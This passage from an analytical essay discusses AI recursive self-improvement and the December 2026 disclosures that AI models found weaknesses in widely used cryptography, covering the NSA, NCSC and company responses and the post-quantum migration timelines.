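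The loop would also make public releases a poorer guide to what companies can do. A model can start helping to build the next one as soon as staff get access to it, even if it is never released. Brinsa singles out the date of staff access as one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment. Companies already had reasons to hold models back, such as safety testing. Self-improvement adds another, since a company may gain more by using its best model and scarce chips for research than by selling access.

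Self-improvement could also widen the gap between companies, since a delay of a few months leaves a follower further behind in capability when progress is faster. If only the leader accelerates, the delay itself grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that this would make it more likely that one developer wins outright.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also some evidence that a lead may not last. If the details could help other developers speed up, those developers could copy at least some of what makes the leader fast, and leaks or departing employees would narrow the gap. A lasting lead therefore depends on secrecy as well as speed. Neither METR's assessment nor the public benchmarks show one company pulling permanently ahead in 2026.

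### Whether people would see it coming

Recursive self-improvement might surprise decision makers less than an unplanned skill in a new model, because so many people expect it. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for it, and outside evaluators now look for it in company records. The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew without surprising its operators, because they understood the process and had instruments to follow it.

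The instruments for measuring AI research are much worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Small differences in *r* near the threshold of 1 have large effects later. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 13 months when *r* is 0.9, and progress fades, but about 11 months when *r* is 1.1, and progress accelerates. An index that puts the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions, is too imprecise to distinguish these cases in time to be useful. Ord argues that even precise measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will approach an asymptote, and suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times.

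The acceleration of 2026 also surprised some of the best-informed observers. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people at the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating. As with DeepSeek, some people had the evidence and others did not believe it or could not see it. But this time much of the evidence was confidential, so an official could not have checked it simply by reading the technical papers.

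Expecting a self-improvement loop also helps only if somebody is prepared to act. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and later promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on the next. Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if six more generations of models followed the start of rapid self-improvement, which he calls optimistic, the waits would add only 84 days. Each wait is also far shorter than the eleven weeks that METR needed to study the company.

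## The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, American officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. AI's proofs of famous conjectures that autumn had surprised forecasters but had not changed any government's plans. The cryptographic findings led the National Security Agency (NSA) to ask the operators of the government's most sensitive networks, which it helps protect, to speed up a change already planned to take years.

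### What public-key cryptography protects

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open network. It also lets anyone check that a piece of software came from its supposed author. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a matching private key. In RSA, one widely used method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. If the primes were 3 and 11, the public key could be the number 33 and the exponent 3. A sender would encrypt the message 4 by cubing it to get 64, then dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, 31. The recipient, whose private exponent is 7, would raise 31 to the seventh power, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, which is 4. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can easily work out the private exponent. The primes used in practice are hundreds of digits long, and no published method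 lets ordinary computers recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

A large enough quantum computer, which exploits quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could recover them. Post-quantum standards are methods that run on ordinary computers but rely on different mathematical problems, which researchers believe even a quantum computer could not solve quickly. NIST, the American standards institute, published its first three in 2024. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a guide dated 1 October 2026, likens the switch to replacing every lock in a city that is still operating.

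### The announcements of 2 to 5 December

On 2 December the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American "SI" companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The agencies judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

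The NSA sounded more worried in a separate release that day, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. It urged the owners, operators and suppliers of those systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat".

The two texts are compatible, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a method exists. Suppose a ministry finishes switching encryption methods in 2030 and its messages must stay secret for ten years. An adversary who records the last message sent under the old method has until 2040 to find a way to read it. Finishing in 2027 would protect three more years of new messages, though not those already recorded. The NSA also warned that some devices are difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so a careless buyer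 in 2026 could be stuck with vulnerable equipment for as long as it lasts.

Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calling it "new" and "valid". The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". His remarks do not rule out a threat from foreign governments.

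In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

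They did not name the algorithms, say how much easier an attack has become, or say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The NSA's technical guidance is a poor basis for guessing which algorithms are affected. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the guidance instructs operators to remove several cryptographic methods but does not say that anyone has weakened them, and none is currently approved for national security systems.

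Some of the early confusion came from different research. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind two of the new standards. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that outside cryptographers called the scale of the computation "galactic". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), several experts said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke two days before the companies' statement, but a weakness still does not necessarily make a practical attack possible.

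### What planners had expected

The findings surprised officials responsible for government cryptography, whose expectations are on record. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 22 June, opens with the threat from large-scale quantum computers. The White House also presented the order to the public as protection while quantum technology evolves. The G7 countries warned about quantum computers in September, and *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that security agencies were especially worried about adversaries storing data to decrypt later. In its October guide, the NSA says that traditional encryption protects networks "today" and that a powerful quantum computer could break it.

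This is better evidence of a mistaken assumption than exists for DeepSeek-R1 or Mythos Preview, because the officials wrote the assumption down before the announcement. However, the companies found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them promptly, so somebody at the NSA may already have known about them when the agency published its October guide. The June order is more reliable evidence, though it too may have left out what officials discussed in secret.

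AI had already been used to find attacks on cryptography before December. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

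The two results also show that "weakness" can mean different things. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack recovered keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone could run the code and see that it worked. The AES result was a subtler speedup, which is harder to check. Even if a computer has verified the proof of such a result, experts still have to read the statement it proves to judge whether it supports the claim. The companies have not said which of the two the December findings resemble.

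In a July passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already moving to new ones. He made an exception for the case in which AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers depend on.

So the public had one warning four months before the announcement and another in October, with the wave of mathematical proofs. Neither showed that cryptography in current use had a flaw. A planner could have concluded from the July results that quantum hardware was no longer the only threat to watch. It is unclear how many did, and the NSA's October guide still described post-quantum cryptography as protection against quantum computers.

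Anyone who judged the danger by the progress of quantum computers would have been tracking the wrong technology. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, with much greater harm, when they waited for Egypt to acquire bombers that its new war plan did not need.

### The right remedy for the wrong reason

Governments already had new standards to replace the threatened cryptography. These rely on different mathematics, so they protect against a flaw in the old methods whether an adversary exploits it with a quantum computer or an ordinary one. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the standards than "post-quantum".

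Much of the response therefore consisted of bringing existing plans forward:

| Who | Plan before December | Position by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of US national security systems | New commercial systems to support the standards by 2027, old ones phased out by 2030 | NSA urged them to accelerate immediately |
| US federal agencies | Most important systems by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, everything by 2035 | Officials said they had further accelerated the effort |
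| British organisations | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 | Timetable unchanged |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish several years from now | Finish in the first half of 2027, critical systems earlier |

Some of the urgency would have existed anyway. Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that operators of national security systems faced a deadline on 1 January, less than a month after the NSA's appeal. The NCSC asked organisations to act urgently but to keep to its existing dates, though Whitehouse said those dates were not optional and that doubts about whether quantum computers would ever arrive did not excuse missing them. Post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

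Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the American guidance. More strikingly, Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to moving their systems years earlier than they had planned.

Without the quantum threat, NIST would have had no reason to start looking for replacements in 2016, and the same discovery could have forced governments to choose new methods in a hurry. Officials needed a smaller response because they had already prepared for another danger with the same remedy. This is a problem for the definition of strategic surprise, which requires a major response, because a discovery can overturn a well-prepared government's central assumption and require only a change of schedule.

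By that definition, the findings are probably a strategic surprise. They overturned a written assumption about where the threat would come from, and they hastened one of the largest switches in the history of computing. But the companies made their statement only three days into the public response, and officials had already committed to most of the work. We don't yet know whether officials will spend much more or finish much sooner.

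The remedy also fit the threat partly by luck, because AI might have found its first serious weakness in the new standards instead of the old methods. Anthropic said that its lattice research lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, although the attack is far beyond practical use. *Cryptographic agility*, from Britain's NCSC, advises organisations to build systems that can change algorithms, because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The NSA likewise wants new equipment to have enough memory and processing power for later replacements. Being able to change algorithms protects against more kinds of surprise than switching to any particular one.

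### How much AI contributed to the models

AI models found the weaknesses, but that is not recursive self-improvement. A model that attacks a cipher is doing mathematics, and the result does not make the next model better. Whether recursive self-improvement was necessary here depends on how the companies developed models capable of this, and how much earlier those models arrived because AI had helped build them.

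The joint statement does not cover how much AI-assisted research contributed to the unreleased models, and no other public evidence settles it. The models date from a period when METR, after studying Anthropic's internal records, judged that AI was probably responsible for most of a roughly twofold speedup in Anthropic's progress. That estimate is disputed, and there is no comparable assessment of OpenAI. The case alone therefore cannot show whether strategic surprise requires recursive self-improvement.

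The July results give some reason to think that a self-improvement loop was not essential. Mythos Preview, mainly a product of human research, was already finding new attacks on cryptographic methods, and its successors may have become better at the same work through further ordinary research. But the July attacks did not force a comparable change of plan, and finding a flaw in cryptography that people use may have required a large further advance. If AI sped up research enough to bring that advance forward by a year, the difference would matter a great deal to a government planning to finish in 2030.

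The evidence on whether Anthropic and OpenAI expected the findings is mixed. Both companies test their models for cryptographic skill before release, so they were looking for this kind of result and almost certainly thought it possible. Yet each had planned to take several more years over its own switch, and probably would not have kept that schedule if it had expected its next models to find such weaknesses. However, the people who set the schedule may not have been the people who trained the models, and neither company has published a forecast from before the discovery.

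### If a rival had found the weaknesses first

The American government had the advantage of learning about the weaknesses from cooperative domestic companies, which could explain the methods, restrict access to them and wait for officials to prepare a public warning. A foreign intelligence service that made the same discovery would have a strong incentive to keep it secret and decrypt the traffic it had stored. Outsiders might see no sign of this for years. A mathematical method is harder to track than a quantum computer because it can be stored in a file and doesn't require unusual hardware.

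RAND uses exercises to study how officials might handle an AI crisis. Its Day After AGI series includes *Cyber Surprise*, a scenario from March 2026. RAND says participants in these exercises play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. They must recommend a response to an acute threat to national or economic security.

Such an exercise can show which options people overlook, what information they ask for and where they disagree. It cannot show how likely the crisis is, because the designers choose the crisis and the players have to accept it. If a hundred groups chose the same response, that would be good evidence only of what similar officials might do in that crisis. The players' reactions are also an imperfect guide to real behavior, because they know that nobody will suffer if they are wrong.

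A real committee facing a rival's discovery would have harder choices than officials had in December. It might not know which systems were exposed, or whether its intelligence was genuine. A public warning would help defenders but could reveal to the rival that the Americans knew about the discovery, and perhaps how they had learned of it.

The December warning had a similar drawback, because foreign laboratories now know that there are weaknesses to find and that AI can find them, much as Soviet physicists knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb could work. Government testers had estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. If that gap also applies to cryptography, and to models that American companies have not released, a Chinese laboratory could have a comparable model by about the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by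 then, but many government systems are not due to finish moving until 2030 or later.
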